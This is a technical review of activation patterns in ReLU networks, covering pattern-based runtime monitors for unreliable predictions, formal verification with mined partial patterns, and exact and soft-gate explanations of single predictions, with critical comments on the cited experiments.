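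Black and colleagues' third prediction was about scaling. Multiplying a hidden activation vector by a growing factor eventually changes the predicted class, and they expected this to happen where boundaries are dense. The evidence only partly supported this. The vector passed through a dense shell of boundaries about halfway to the origin when they scaled it down. As they scaled it up, it crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, but the predicted class still often changed, which can happen even within a single region. They conclude that boundaries seem to mark only the lower end of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning.

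### The case for directions

Black and colleagues say they are not sure that regions are worth the extra difficulty. When they posted the work online, another researcher objected that directions may already be enough. Explaining a network by directions doesn't require the network to be linear, because nonlinear units can turn meaningful directions in one layer into new meaningful directions in the next, and one can study how. Also, every ReLU network, even an untrained one, divides its input space into regions, so the existence of regions alone is no reason to look for meaning in them.

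The objection is stronger for transformers, the type of network used for language models. Layer normalisation rescales the activations to roughly a standard length before each layer processes them. This hardly affects a feature that is a direction, but it could move the activations into a different region. Training should therefore favour meaningful directions over meaningful regions.

The authors replied that this seemed reasonable, though they had not studied it, and that a network can have both. If all the boundaries pass through the origin, as they do in a network without biases, rescaling never moves the activations into another region. They think regions matter only for what a purely linear description cannot explain, and that any full explanation has to account for the nonlinear units somewhere.

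The reply shows that the two descriptions are compatible. A reason to prefer regions would be a behaviour that regions predict and directions don't. The scaling experiment could have provided such a behaviour, but it only partly succeeded.

Another difficulty is combining features. If one direction represents dogs and another represents snow, adding them can describe a dog in snow. Clustering assigns each example to a single cluster, so it can't build a description from parts this way. One suggestion is to look for groups of gates that change together, but these groups would probably interact, in which case one couldn't simply add them.

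### Later evidence from language models

Later studies of language models have mostly tested whether similar texts activate the same units. To run a model faster, *CoreInfer* (2024) computes only a set of "core neurons" selected for each sentence. It found that news sentences on the same topic (business, sport, world affairs or science) shared more core neurons, especially in deeper layers. Sentences closer in meaning, as measured by a separate language model, also shared more. But sentences on the same topic also share words, so a fair test would check whether the core neurons predict the topic better than the words do.

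Shared vocabulary is also a problem in *Unraveling Babel* (2024), which compared activation patterns across languages in models including Llama 2 and Mistral. Related languages tended to have similar patterns. The paper suggests that English patterns resemble those of the Romance languages because the languages share an alphabet and many words, which are similarities between the inputs. It also compares one combined pattern per language, so it doesn't test whether a model treats two sentences with similar patterns alike.

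When a model has smooth units, a researcher has to choose how to turn their activations into bits. *Unsupervised detection of semantic correlations in big data* (2024) uses one bit per unit for a ResNet, where a ReLU's output is either zero or positive, but two bits per activation in an experiment with the language model Pythia. Results for models with smooth units therefore depend partly on this choice, which isn't needed for units that are simply on or off.

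### Detecting unreliable predictions

If a network treats inputs with similar patterns alike, its past mistakes and successes should help predict whether it is right about a new input, and an unfamiliar pattern would be a reason for caution. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, built a monitor on this idea, with self-driving cars in mind. For each class, it stores the patterns that all correctly classified training images produced in a layer near the output. When the network assigns a new image to a class, the monitor gives a warning unless the image's pattern is within a chosen Hamming distance of one stored for that class.

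One monitor of activation patterns was tested on MNIST digits, with a layer of 40 gates, and on German traffic signs. The networks misclassified 1.19% of the digits and 3.27% of the signs. The traffic-sign monitor covered only the stop sign and used a partial pattern of 21 of the layer's 84 gates, chosen for their influence on the output. Other researchers mine partial patterns for each class to prove properties of a network.

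| Allowed Hamming distance | MNIST: images with a warning | MNIST: share of these misclassified | Signs: images with a warning | Signs: share of these misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| 3 | – | – | 4.58% | 54.54% |

Exact matching was too strict for the signs, since it gave a warning for a third of the images. With complete patterns it would be useless, because almost every new image would trigger a warning. Allowing a few gates to differ makes each warning more likely to indicate a mistake, but the monitor then misses more mistakes. On MNIST, exact matching caught about 69% of the network's mistakes, while allowing two differing gates caught only 16%. The other 84% had patterns very close to those of correctly classified training images. Cheng and colleagues don't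 compare the monitor with the simplest alternative, a warning whenever the network's confidence is low.

Ji, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks*, do make this comparison. Instead of a cut-off, they give each training image a weight that falls smoothly with its Hamming distance H from the new image:

exp(−H² / 2ρ²).

If ρ is 10, a training image whose pattern differs from the new one in 10 gates has a weight of 0.61, and one that differs in 30 gates has a weight of 0.01. The sum of the weights measures how densely the training data surround the new pattern. A prediction counts as unreliable if this density is low or if the network misclassified many of the nearby training images. Some smoothing of this kind is unavoidable because most test images fall in regions without training images.

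The score comes from a theorem that bounds an error rate averaged over nearby patterns:

smoothed training error + (1/P) · √(log(2/δ) / 2N).

P is the density after normalisation, N is the number of training images, and the bound holds with probability greater than 1 − δ. The bound is loose and doesn't limit the error within the new image's own region, so the evidence for the method comes from experiments.

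Ji and colleagues used the gates of the last ReLU layer in networks trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the probability that the method rates a random bad case as less reliable than a random good one, so guessing would score 0.5. The bad cases are images from another data set or CIFAR-10 images that the network misclassified. Entropy measures how evenly the network spreads its probabilities over the classes, and cluster distance uses the numerical values of the network's features.

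| Bad cases | Network | Pattern density | Entropy | Cluster distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images | VGG16 | 0.858 | 0.853 | 0.862 |
| CIFAR-100 images | ResNet50 | 0.862 | 0.822 | 0.867 |
| House numbers | VGG16 | 0.886 | 0.869 | 0.870 |
| House numbers | ResNet50 | 0.915 | 0.858 | 0.892 |
| Misclassified images | VGG16 | 0.907 | 0.914 | 0.901 |
| Misclassified images | ResNet50 | 0.889 | 0.890 | 0.867 |

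Pattern density was better than entropy at detecting images from other data sets, but no better at finding the network's mistakes on ordinary images. Entropy also takes much less computation, since the network already outputs the probabilities. Pattern density and cluster distance performed similarly, which suggests that, for this task, the gates of the last layer contain most of the information in the numerical features.

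The density also reflected what the images showed. CIFAR-10 consists mostly of mammals and vehicles, and the method tended to rate CIFAR-100 images of mammals and vehicles as more reliable than other CIFAR-100 images. The correlation was stronger for this method than for any other tested.

*Dual Graphs of Polyhedral Decompositions for the Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2022) uses gate patterns to detect adversarial images. It leaves open how well the method works compared with existing ones, and whether the method detects adversarial images specifically or any unfamiliar image.

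Many newer detectors no longer rely on gates alone, which record neither how strongly a unit is on nor how much it affects the output. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), an overview of such monitors, describes some that record the range of values each unit takes on the training data. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Activation Coverage*, combine each unit's output with its influence on the network's decision, and report better results than 21 earlier methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

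Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, use patterns only to group training images. In fully connected networks, they group the images of each class by the Hamming distance between their patterns, then record the range of every pre-activation within each group. A new image's score is the number of its pre-activations that fall outside the ranges of the best-fitting group in its predicted class.

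For convolutional networks, activation patterns can be compared by the fraction of positions at which each channel is on, instead of by individual gates. A channel applies the same weights at every position in the image, so moving an object also shifts the pattern of gates that respond to it. If a channel is on at every second position, a shift of one position flips all its gates, which makes the Hamming distance as large as possible but leaves the fraction at one half.

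## Activation patterns in place of input neighbourhoods in formal verification

A monitor uses a familiar activation pattern as evidence that a prediction is right, whereas formal verification requires proof. A verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a property, such as "the input gets the class 1", and tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the set or to find a counterexample.

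Formal verification usually checks a property over a small ball around one known input. For images, the ball contains every image that differs from the known one by at most ε in each pixel, and the property, called local robustness, is that the network assigns them all the same class. Both *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) and *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) describe local robustness as the property most studied in verification research.

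In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) call the use of input neighbourhoods "data as specification". They propose "neural representation as specification" instead, where the set to be verified contains all inputs that share a partial activation pattern.

### The two kinds of set in a small network

Suppose the two-gate network f(x) = 2 ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) puts an input in class A when its output is positive. The inputs whose coordinates each differ from those of (0.7, 0.25) by at most 0.1 form a ball, and the first gate is on throughout it. The second gate's pre-activation can be anywhere from −0.25 to 0.15, so a verifier has to check two cases. The output is at least 0.5 with the second gate off and at least 0.55 with it on, so the whole ball is in class A.

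All inputs with the first gate on and the second off share the map 2x₁ − 2x₂, which is positive wherever the first gate is on, so a single case covers an infinite wedge. But the wedge leaves out (1, 0.5), which is also in class A. Leaving the second gate free would include that point, but also (3, 2), where the output is −2, so the proof would fail.

If k gates can take either state, a verifier may have to consider up to 2ᵏ cases. *E-Globe* (2026) describes verification as a search over activation patterns for the worst case. Fixing some gates in advance shortens the search.

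### Why balls miss new images

Balls small enough to verify rarely contain a second real image. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the closest two images in the MNIST test set are 0.33 apart (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025, *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*). The largest radius for MNIST in the 2021 verification competition was 0.05. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, report that even balls of radius 0.2 cover no test images. They show two 1s that are 0.53 apart, with an adversarial example 0.2 from one of them. A ball around that image large enough to include the other 1 would also include the adversarial example, so it could not be verified.

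The zero is partly due to how the ball measures distance. Moving a pen stroke sideways by one pixel can change some pixels by almost the full range, which puts the new image outside any small ball. Researchers also designed these balls to test resistance to small changes, not to cover new images. One can always centre a ball on a new image, but this takes another run of the verifier.

### Mining a partial pattern

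Geng, Le and colleagues find a partial pattern for each class as follows:

1. Run every training image of the class through the network and record its gates.
2. For each gate, calculate the share of these images for which it is on.
3. If the share is at least δ, require the gate to be on. If it is at most 1 − δ, require it to be off. Otherwise, leave it free.
4. Ask a verifier whether every input that follows the pattern gets the class.

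The threshold δ has to be above 0.5, since otherwise a gate could qualify as both on and off.

Their example is a network with six ReLUs that correctly classifies 20 points in a plane, ten from each class. The first two rows of the table show how many points turn each gate on.

| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 | Gate 3 | Gate 4 | Gate 5 | Gate 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 0, points with gate on | 10 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
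| Class 1, points with gate on | 8 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Class 0, pattern for δ = 1 | on | free | off | on | off | on |
| Class 1, pattern for δ = 1 | free | on | off | off | on | free |
| Class 0, pattern for δ = 0.8 | on | off | off | on | off | on |
| Class 1, pattern for δ = 0.8 | on | on | off | off | on | off |

(The paper prints the fourth and fifth states for class 1 the other way round, but its own counts give the states shown here.)

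With δ = 1, all ten points of each class follow their pattern. With δ = 0.8, no gate is free, and only eight points of class 0 and seven of class 1 still follow theirs. Lowering δ makes the pattern stricter, because more gates qualify, although Geng, Le and colleagues call it a relaxation.

No input can follow both classes' patterns, because the patterns require opposite states for gates 4 and 5. Geng, Le and colleagues call this non-ambiguity and check it for every pair of classes.

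### Coverage and guarantee

The method was tested on an MNIST network with four layers of 256 ReLUs. The table shows how many test images follow the patterns, and the last two columns add up the results for all ten digits.

| δ | 1s that follow the pattern for 1 | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Cases of an image following another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 of 1,135 | 9,749 of 10,000 | 208 |
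| 0.99 | 959 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 778 | 0 |

For δ = 0.99, the verifier Marabou proved that the network classifies every possible image that follows the pattern for 1 as a 1. The pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of 1s, or 84%.

For δ = 1, the pattern covers 99% of the 1s, but verification fails. Even within a ball of radius 0.2 around one image, Marabou found inputs that follow the pattern but that the network assigns to another class. It could rule out only two of the nine wrong classes in that ball.

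This trade-off is unavoidable for any single pattern. Adding a gate can only shrink the set of inputs the pattern covers, and because a proof for a set also holds for all its subsets, it makes a proof more likely to succeed. A pattern with no gates covers every input and can't guarantee a class. If the pattern includes every gate, it selects one affine map and is easy to check, but it usually covers only one image in the data set.

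Coverage falls quickly as δ falls because the threshold applies to each gate separately, and exceptions that are rare for any one gate can add up over hundreds of gates. Coverage of 84% is still far higher than it would be if exceptions were independent, so either the exceptions are concentrated in a few images or many gates have far fewer exceptions than δ allows.

The 84% figure is also the highest for any digit. With δ = 0.99, coverage is 71% for 8s and 78% for all digits together. Images of 1s are much more alike than images of other digits, which makes a common pattern easier to find.

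### Limits of the guarantee

The proof does not apply to the 176 test images of 1s that don't follow the pattern, even if the network classifies them correctly.

For an image that follows the pattern, the proof adds little about that image's prediction. Checking the gates requires running the network through all the layers the pattern includes, and finishing the run gives the predicted class. The proof also shows that these gate states are enough to determine the class, whatever the remaining gates do.

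An image can follow the pattern and still be vulnerable to small changes. If it lies near the edge of the pattern's region, a small change can flip one of the required gates and move it out of the region, where the network may give another class. One training point in the six-unit example is so close to the edge that a box around it may contain an input with a different class. This matters in practice because gate margins in ordinary networks are small. A verified ball, by contrast, gives a distance within which the class can't change.

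Geng, Le and colleagues suggest that their verified pattern could serve as a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1. But Marabou compares the pattern only with the network's output, not with human judgement. If a meaningless arrangement of pixels follows the pattern and the network classifies it as a 1, the proof still succeeds.

The evidence that the region matches human judgement is statistical. With δ = 0.99, no test image of another digit followed the pattern for 1. Across all ten digits, 7,839 test images followed some pattern, and 24 of them followed the pattern for a digit other than their label. Some of these labels may be wrong. Geng, Le and colleagues show several images that a person might read as the network does, such as one labelled 7 that looks like a 1.

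### Adding a pattern to a ball

A verifier can also restrict a ball to the inputs that follow a pattern. Geng, Le and colleagues tried this on images from the 2021 competition that were known to have adversarial examples in their balls. On MNIST, with δ = 0.99, Marabou verified six of seven such images at a radius of 0.3, which is six times the largest radius in the competition.

On CIFAR-10, they used a convolutional network with 2,568 ReLUs. The table shows how many of seven images Marabou verified.

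| Radius | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.024 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.12 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Three images therefore passed at ten times the usual radius. Each proof ruled out only one of the nine wrong classes, the next one in numerical order.

These results don't make the network more robust. The adversarial examples are still in the ball, and the pattern only removes them from the set that Marabou has to check. According to the paper, multiplying the radius by ten multiplies the ball's volume by 10³⁰⁷², but the proof covers only the part of the ball that follows the pattern. That part may contain few real photographs. On MNIST, the patterns with δ = 0.90 covered 8% of the test images.

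### Removing unnecessary gates

A gate may qualify for the pattern because it has the same state for nearly every image of a class, even though the proof doesn't need it. Geng, Wang and colleagues therefore look for minimal patterns, from which no gate can be removed without the proof failing. A class can have several minimal patterns of different sizes.

Their simplest method starts from a mined pattern and frees one gate at a time, running the verifier after each. The gate stays free if the proof still succeeds, and goes back into the pattern if the proof fails or takes more than five minutes. A faster version frees random groups of gates. The third method generates adversarial examples, keeps only the gates whose state in at least one example differs from their state in the pattern, and runs the verifier only at the end.

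The table gives their results for the digit 1, using the same MNIST network and δ = 0.99.

| Method | Gates in the pattern | Runs of the verifier | Test images of 1s covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mined pattern | 745 | 1 | 70.1% |
| Free one gate at a time | 491 | 745 | 98.6% |
| Free random groups | 559 | 27 | 93.7% |
| Use adversarial examples | 630 | 18 | 85.5% |

About a third of the gates in the mined pattern were unnecessary, and freeing them raised coverage almost to the level of the unverified pattern with δ = 1. Much of the coverage lost in 2022 was therefore due to how Geng, Le and colleagues chose the gates. Raising δ frees the gates that vary most within the class, but some of these may be needed to exclude adversarial examples.

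In a smaller network that classifies breast tumours, the same method reduced the pattern for one class from 102 gates to 31 and raised test coverage from 81% to 95%.

However, the MNIST figures warrant caution. The mined pattern covers 70% of the 1s here but 84% in the 2022 paper, with the same network and threshold. Geng, Wang and colleagues accept a pattern whether the proof succeeds everywhere or only within a ball, and they don't specify which applies to MNIST. If they used a ball, the guarantee doesn't extend to all the images the pattern covers. Their appendix also repeats the results for digits 0, 1 and 4 almost unchanged for other digits, which suggests a copying error.

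### Patterns as steps in a proof

In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Gopinath, Converse and colleagues had already used partial patterns as conditions that guarantee an output. They distinguish input properties from layer properties. If an input property includes a gate, it also includes every earlier gate that feeds into that gate, so the inputs that satisfy the property form a convex region. A layer property includes gates from only one layer, and the inputs that satisfy it form a union of convex regions.

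In their example, the first layer computes a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂). The second computes ReLU(0.5a − 0.2b) and ReLU(−0.5a + 0.1b), and the network outputs class 1 if the first is larger. To find an input property, they start from the complete pattern of the input (1, −1) and free whole layers, beginning with the last. The second layer can be freed because its first gate is always on and its second always off when a is on and b is off. Neither first-layer gate can be freed, so the input property is "a on, b off".

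The layer property "first unit of the second layer on, second unit off" also guarantees class 1 and covers more inputs, such as (1, 0), where a and b are both on.

The difference was large on MNIST, in a network with ten layers of ten ReLUs. One input property for the digit 9 needed all 100 gates and covered a single training image, while a layer property for the digit 6 used only six gates from the seventh layer and covered 5,145 images.

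To find layer properties, Gopinath and colleagues train a decision tree that predicts the class from the gates of one layer. Each path through the tree gives a partial pattern. If the verifier finds a counterexample, they add to the pattern the other gates in the layer that have the same state for every training input the pattern covers.

They used such patterns to speed up proofs about ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The network they studied has six layers of 50 ReLUs and recommends one of five actions, such as a strong left turn. To prove that every input in a region A gets a recommendation B, they first proved that every input in A follows a layer pattern, and then that the pattern guarantees B. For one property, this took seven minutes instead of 31. But they had to add gates until the pattern constrained 48 of the layer's 50, which made it nearly a complete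 pattern for that layer.

For the other two properties, no single pattern covered the region, so they divided the region and checked the parts in parallel. A direct attempt to prove one property had exceeded a 12-hour limit. With patterns, the longest parallel job took just over two hours, although the total computing time may have been much longer.

Gopinath and colleagues also computed boxes inside the regions of their patterns, each giving a range for quantities such as the other aircraft's distance, direction and speed. Experts on the system read these boxes and confirmed that some of the recommendations were right. Such a check is much harder when the inputs are 784 pixel values.

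### Larger networks

Pattern verification has not scaled to large image classifiers. Geng, Wang and colleagues mined patterns from 8,192 units of VGG-19, a 19-layer ImageNet classifier, but could not verify them. They found that the patterns excluded every adversarial image they generated, but this is weak evidence because the attacks were designed only to change the predicted class, not also to preserve the pattern.

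*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) extends the earlier method to rules about the units' numerical values. In a small convolutional MNIST network, an on/off rule for the digit 2 covered only 18% of the test images of that digit, and the verifier could rule out only six of the nine wrong classes before it ran out of time. A rule with numerical thresholds for the digit 5 covered 78%, and the proof took 15 seconds. The comparison is biased against on/off rules because the numerical rule applies to the ten units of the final layer, one for each class.

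Gopinath and colleagues also mined rules from CLIP, a large model that matches images with text, to predict when it would confuse cars and trucks. These rules use numerical values too, and they were tested on images but not proved. The best rule for correct predictions was right for 67% of the test images it covered, and the best rule for mistakes was right for 36%.

A pattern also applies only to the network it came from. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) argues for specifications that carry over to other networks and that people can check against their knowledge of the task. *AutoSpec* (2024) criticises pattern mining as dependent on the architecture and difficult to apply to larger models.

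Verification can also start from the output. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2024) approximates the set of all inputs that produce a chosen output, using simple shapes that lie inside the set or enclose it. This avoids choosing a pattern in advance, but *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) notes that such methods are still hard to scale.

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen keep the balls and use patterns only to group them. Their verifier, BaVerLy, checks the balls around several images of the same class together. If a gate is on for one image and off for another, it can take either state in the combined set, which may create extra cases, so BaVerLy groups images whose complete patterns have a small Hamming distance. It handles each ball separately in the early layers and combines them in later ones.

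On networks with up to 7,144 ReLUs, BaVerLy was 2.3 times as fast on average as checking the balls one by one. Most of this gain doesn't depend on using patterns to choose the groups. On three classes of CIFAR-10, grouping by pattern was only 1.13 times as fast on average as grouping by two standard measures of how similar the images look.

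## Explaining one prediction with the gates frozen

A verifier proves a property of all inputs with a given activation pattern, but a person affected by a network's decision usually wants to know about one input. For a ReLU network, the effective map at that input is an obvious candidate for an explanation because it reproduces the network's output exactly, using one weight per input coordinate. Whether it explains the decision depends on what else we expect of an explanation.

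### Reading the effective map

*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) turns this idea into a method called OpenBox. It records an input's activation pattern, multiplies out the effective map, and reads off the row of the slope for each class. For an image, each row gives one weight per pixel. Chu and colleagues want explanations to be exact, meaning they come from a model mathematically equivalent to the network, and consistent, meaning similar inputs get similar explanations.

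An experiment compared OpenBox with LIME, a popular method that makes many altered copies of an input, runs them through the network and fits a simple model to the results. The networks had only ten hidden ReLUs and were trained on Fashion-MNIST images, either to tell ankle boots from bags or to tell coats from pullovers. On 600 test images per task, OpenBox's predictions always matched the network's. LIME's were far off for coats and pullovers, and some of the probabilities it gave were outside the range from 0 to 1.

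OpenBox's perfect score follows from algebra, so it is weak evidence that the weights are a good explanation. A more demanding test was to set an image's highest-weighted pixels to zero and see how much the network's prediction changed. In both tasks, zeroing the pixels OpenBox selected changed the prediction more, on average, than zeroing those LIME selected.

An exact explanation can still be hard to read. Chu and colleagues describe the weights in the effective map as cluttered for coats and pullovers. When they trained a network whose own weights had to be non-negative and mostly zero, its effective map clearly highlighted the collar and breast of coats and the shoulders of pullovers. The method of explanation was the same, so the improvement came from changing the network. Test accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 86.8% for the original network.

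### One explanation per region

All inputs in an activation region get the same explanation because they share an effective map. Chu and colleagues tested how often this makes explanations of similar images consistent by comparing each test image's explanation with that of its nearest neighbour in pixel space. The two explanations were identical for about half of the images. LIME's explanations of neighbouring images were much less alike.

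However, these networks have very few regions. Chu and colleagues found 78 activation patterns for boots and bags and 23 for coats and pullovers. In the constrained network for coats and pullovers, a single region contained 7,874 of the 8,000 training images, so nearly every image got the same explanation.

Their results suggest that most of this network's lead over the logistic regression baseline came from finding better linear weights. They describe the network as dividing and conquering, because it sets aside 126 awkward images so that one linear classifier can separate the rest. Setting those images aside can account for at most 1.6 percentage points of the lead. The classifier in the large region is right for 89.4% of the images there, and these correctly classified images make up 88% of the whole training set. The baseline, also a linear classifier, reached only 84.7%.

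The consistency argument rarely applies in larger networks. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026) calculate the same maps with a method called ReLU Region Reasoning. Their networks used between 12 and 35 regions for the Iris data set, which has four measurements per flower. For MNIST digits, they found 9,921 to 9,996 regions, almost one for every image they analysed. Two drawings of the same digit therefore almost never get the same explanation by sharing a region.

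Barua and colleagues also report perfect stability, but they mean that the ranking of the features stays the same when an explanation is repeated. They ran each explanation 50 times with different random seeds. LIME's rankings changed a great deal, with an average correlation between runs of only 0.09 on a data set of spam emails. ReLU Region Reasoning scored 1.00 on every data set, as any method without randomness would. Repeatability is useful, but this test doesn't measure whether a slightly different input gets a similar explanation.

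### Dividing the output among the inputs

Even when the exact map is known, an input coordinate's contribution can be defined in different ways. A common choice is the coordinate's weight times its value. In the two-gate network f(x) = 2 ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), the map at (0.7, 0.25) is 2x₁ − 2x₂. The first coordinate contributes 1.4 and the second −0.5, which add up to the output of 0.9.

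This choice leaves the offset unassigned when there is one. Szymanski and colleagues avoid that by measuring each coordinate from the nearest point where the map gives zero. If the output is v and the slope is w, the contribution of coordinate j works out to

v · wⱼ² / ‖w‖².

At (0.7, 0.25), the second method gives each coordinate a contribution of 0.45, whereas the first gave x₂ a negative contribution. Both methods use the same exact map, and in each the contributions add up to 0.9, so the map alone doesn't determine which coordinate was responsible.

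Because the formula squares the weight, every contribution also has the same sign as the output, so no pixel can count against a class with a positive score. Szymanski and colleagues drew these contributions for VGG16 on ImageNet photographs and found that they explained the network's behavior poorly. They argue that this is because patterns across groups of pixels matter, rather than single pixels. They therefore collect the contributions for all the units in a layer and use singular value decomposition to split them into a few image-sized patterns that the units share.

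Barua and colleagues use the derivative of the softmax to convert contributions to the scores into contributions to the predicted probability, and they call the result exact. But the softmax is nonlinear, so its derivative gives the right change in probability only for very small changes in the scores, even within a region where the scores are affine.

### Jumps at a boundary

An explanation that is exact on both sides of a boundary can still change abruptly across it. This happens between two inputs to the two-gate network that differ by only 0.002 in the second coordinate.

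| Input | Output | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.299) | 0.802 | 1.4 | −0.598 | 0 |
| (0.7, 0.301) | 0.797 | 0.7 | −0.903 | 1 |

The output hardly changes, but the contribution of x₁ halves, although x₁ itself is the same.

Satkiewicz (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on ReLU Networks*, argues that such jumps make the gradients of image classifiers look like noise. Ordinary training does little to reduce the difference in slope across a boundary, because that difference has almost no effect on the output. The gradient therefore includes full-strength contributions from units that are barely on and may be unrelated to what the image shows.

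According to Satkiewicz, the slopes can differ by any vector at right angles to the input (counting the offset as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1). For a single gate, continuity limits the difference further. The two maps agree along the whole boundary, so they can differ only by a multiple of the gate's pre-activation, which is x₁ + x₂ − 1 in the example. But the change in slope can still be large, and an image may lie close to many gates' boundaries at once.

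Inputs often lie very close to a boundary, as Lee and colleagues found on MNIST. Even in Barua and colleagues' simplest Iris network, with one layer of eight ReLUs, 73% of the test flowers lay within half a standard deviation of a boundary. Barua and colleagues recommend their method for asking what would happen if a measurement changed, but for most of the test flowers the answer is guaranteed only for small changes. They report shorter distances for deeper networks, but those figures are unreliable because, for later layers, they divide the pre-activation by the size of the unit's weights. This gives a distance in the previous layer's outputs rather than in the measurements.

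An explanation can stay approximately right beyond the region where it is exact, provided the neighbouring maps are similar. Zhang and Wu's finding that neighbouring regions have related slopes supports this. So does *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2020), which grouped the affine maps of digit classifiers into clusters and preserved much of the networks' accuracy. Exactness at one input doesn't determine how far an explanation extends, so that has to be measured in each network.

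### Soft gates for ImageNet models

Satkiewicz proposes to give up exactness in return for smoother explanations. The network runs normally, with hard gates, and makes its usual prediction. When the software then works backwards through the layers to calculate the gradient, it replaces each gate with

sigmoid(z / 0.3),

where z is the unit's pre-activation. Satkiewicz calls the resulting modified gradient an excitation pullback.

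A unit with z = 0.03 now has a gate of 0.525 instead of 1, and one with z = −0.03 has a gate of 0.475 instead of 0. At z = 1.5 the gate is 0.993, close to the hard gate's value of 1. The gates multiply along each path through the network, so a path through five units with z = 0.03 gets a weight of 0.04, while a path through five units with z = 1.5 gets 0.97. A path through four units with z = 1.5 and one with z = −0.03 gets 0.46, although hard gates would give it a weight of 0.

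In the two-gate network, the hard slope jumps from (2, −2) to (1, −3) between (0.7, 0.299) and (0.7, 0.301). The soft slope is about (1.08, −2.08) at both points, but it is not the network's true slope at either, and it no longer reproduces the network's output. With soft gates, the output at the first point would be 0.64 instead of 0.80.

Satkiewicz tried the method on three classifiers pretrained on ImageNet: ResNet50, VGG11 with batch normalisation, and DenseNet121. In max-pooling layers, the method similarly replaced the choice of a single maximum with a softmax over the window. The test images came from five classes, such as churches and golf balls. For each image, Satkiewicz calculated the pullback for all five classes and for "ostrich". The pullbacks showed recognisable features of the objects, while the ordinary gradients looked like noise.

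Satkiewicz also changed the images step by step in the direction of the pullback for a chosen class. Features of that class soon became visible in the changes. The same procedure with ordinary gradients produced barely discernible features. The results looked similar across the three networks and for any constant between about 0.15 and 0.5, not just the original 0.3.

The evidence consists of pictures that Satkiewicz judged by eye. A picture can look sensible without reflecting what the network used, and smoothing alone could make a noisy picture look better. Chu and colleagues' test, which removes the highlighted pixels and measures the change in the prediction, would be more informative.

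The soft gates also depend on the scale of each unit's weights. Rescaling a unit leaves the network's function and its hard gates unchanged, but making the pre-activation 100 times as large makes the soft gate nearly hard, which changes the explanation. Satkiewicz credits batch normalisation with keeping the pre-activations of different units on comparable scales, so that one formula works for all of them. Satkiewicz found it harder to obtain pullbacks of similar quality with newer ResNet50 weights, and suspects that the pre-activations in that version are distributed differently.

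### The path stability hypothesis

Satkiewicz proposes the path stability hypothesis to argue that these pictures are faithful as well as attractive. Under this hypothesis, each input has a fixed set of paths that largely determines the network's output from early in training onwards, even though individual gates keep switching. More precisely, if we add up the contributions of only those paths for each training input, using the weights from any later time, the sums should correlate strongly with the network's actual outputs, for example above 0.9.

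Satkiewicz thinks it too optimistic to assume that the gates themselves settle early. The hypothesis avoids this assumption by allowing sets of paths that no activation pattern can select. Suppose a network has two hidden layers with two units each, and the path through the first unit of each layer and the path through the second unit of each layer are both active. Then all four units are on, so the two crossing paths are active too. The fixed set can include the first two paths without the crossing ones.

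Under the hypothesis, this set can also be identified from the trained network's pre-activations, because the paths in it run through strongly active units. If so, soft gates approximate the fixed set better than hard gates do, and the excitation pullback is closer than the true gradient to what mainly determines the decision.

Satkiewicz's evidence is indirect. Pruning shows that many weights are unnecessary, and work on the "lottery ticket" hypothesis suggests that small subnetworks that can perform well often emerge early in training. Lakshminarayanan and Singh's experiments show that gates matter, because gates copied from trained networks recovered most of those networks' accuracy. None of these findings identifies a fixed set of paths. The ImageNet experiments cannot identify one either, because they used finished networks and the hypothesis is about what happens during training.

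Some evidence suggests that the gates don't stabilize early. For instance, Lakshminarayanan and Singh's copied gates kept improving until the end of training. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, which allows the gates to change, but it makes Satkiewicz's use of the same research as support less convincing.

The first part of the hypothesis may also be too easy to satisfy. A network can have billions of paths, and the fixed set may differ from one training input to the next, so one could perhaps find a set that matches the outputs throughout training even if it had no special role. The claim that one can identify the set from the final pre-activations is more interesting because it could more easily turn out to be false. One could test it in a small network by saving the weights throughout training, using the final soft gates to choose the paths, and checking how well those paths alone reproduce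 the earlier outputs.

### Why a unit is off

A unit that is off contributes nothing to the effective map. At (0.7, 0.25), for example, the second unit of the two-gate network is off, and the effective map is 2x₁ − 2x₂. But the output follows this map only because x₁ + x₂ is no greater than 1, so an explanation that omits this condition is incomplete.

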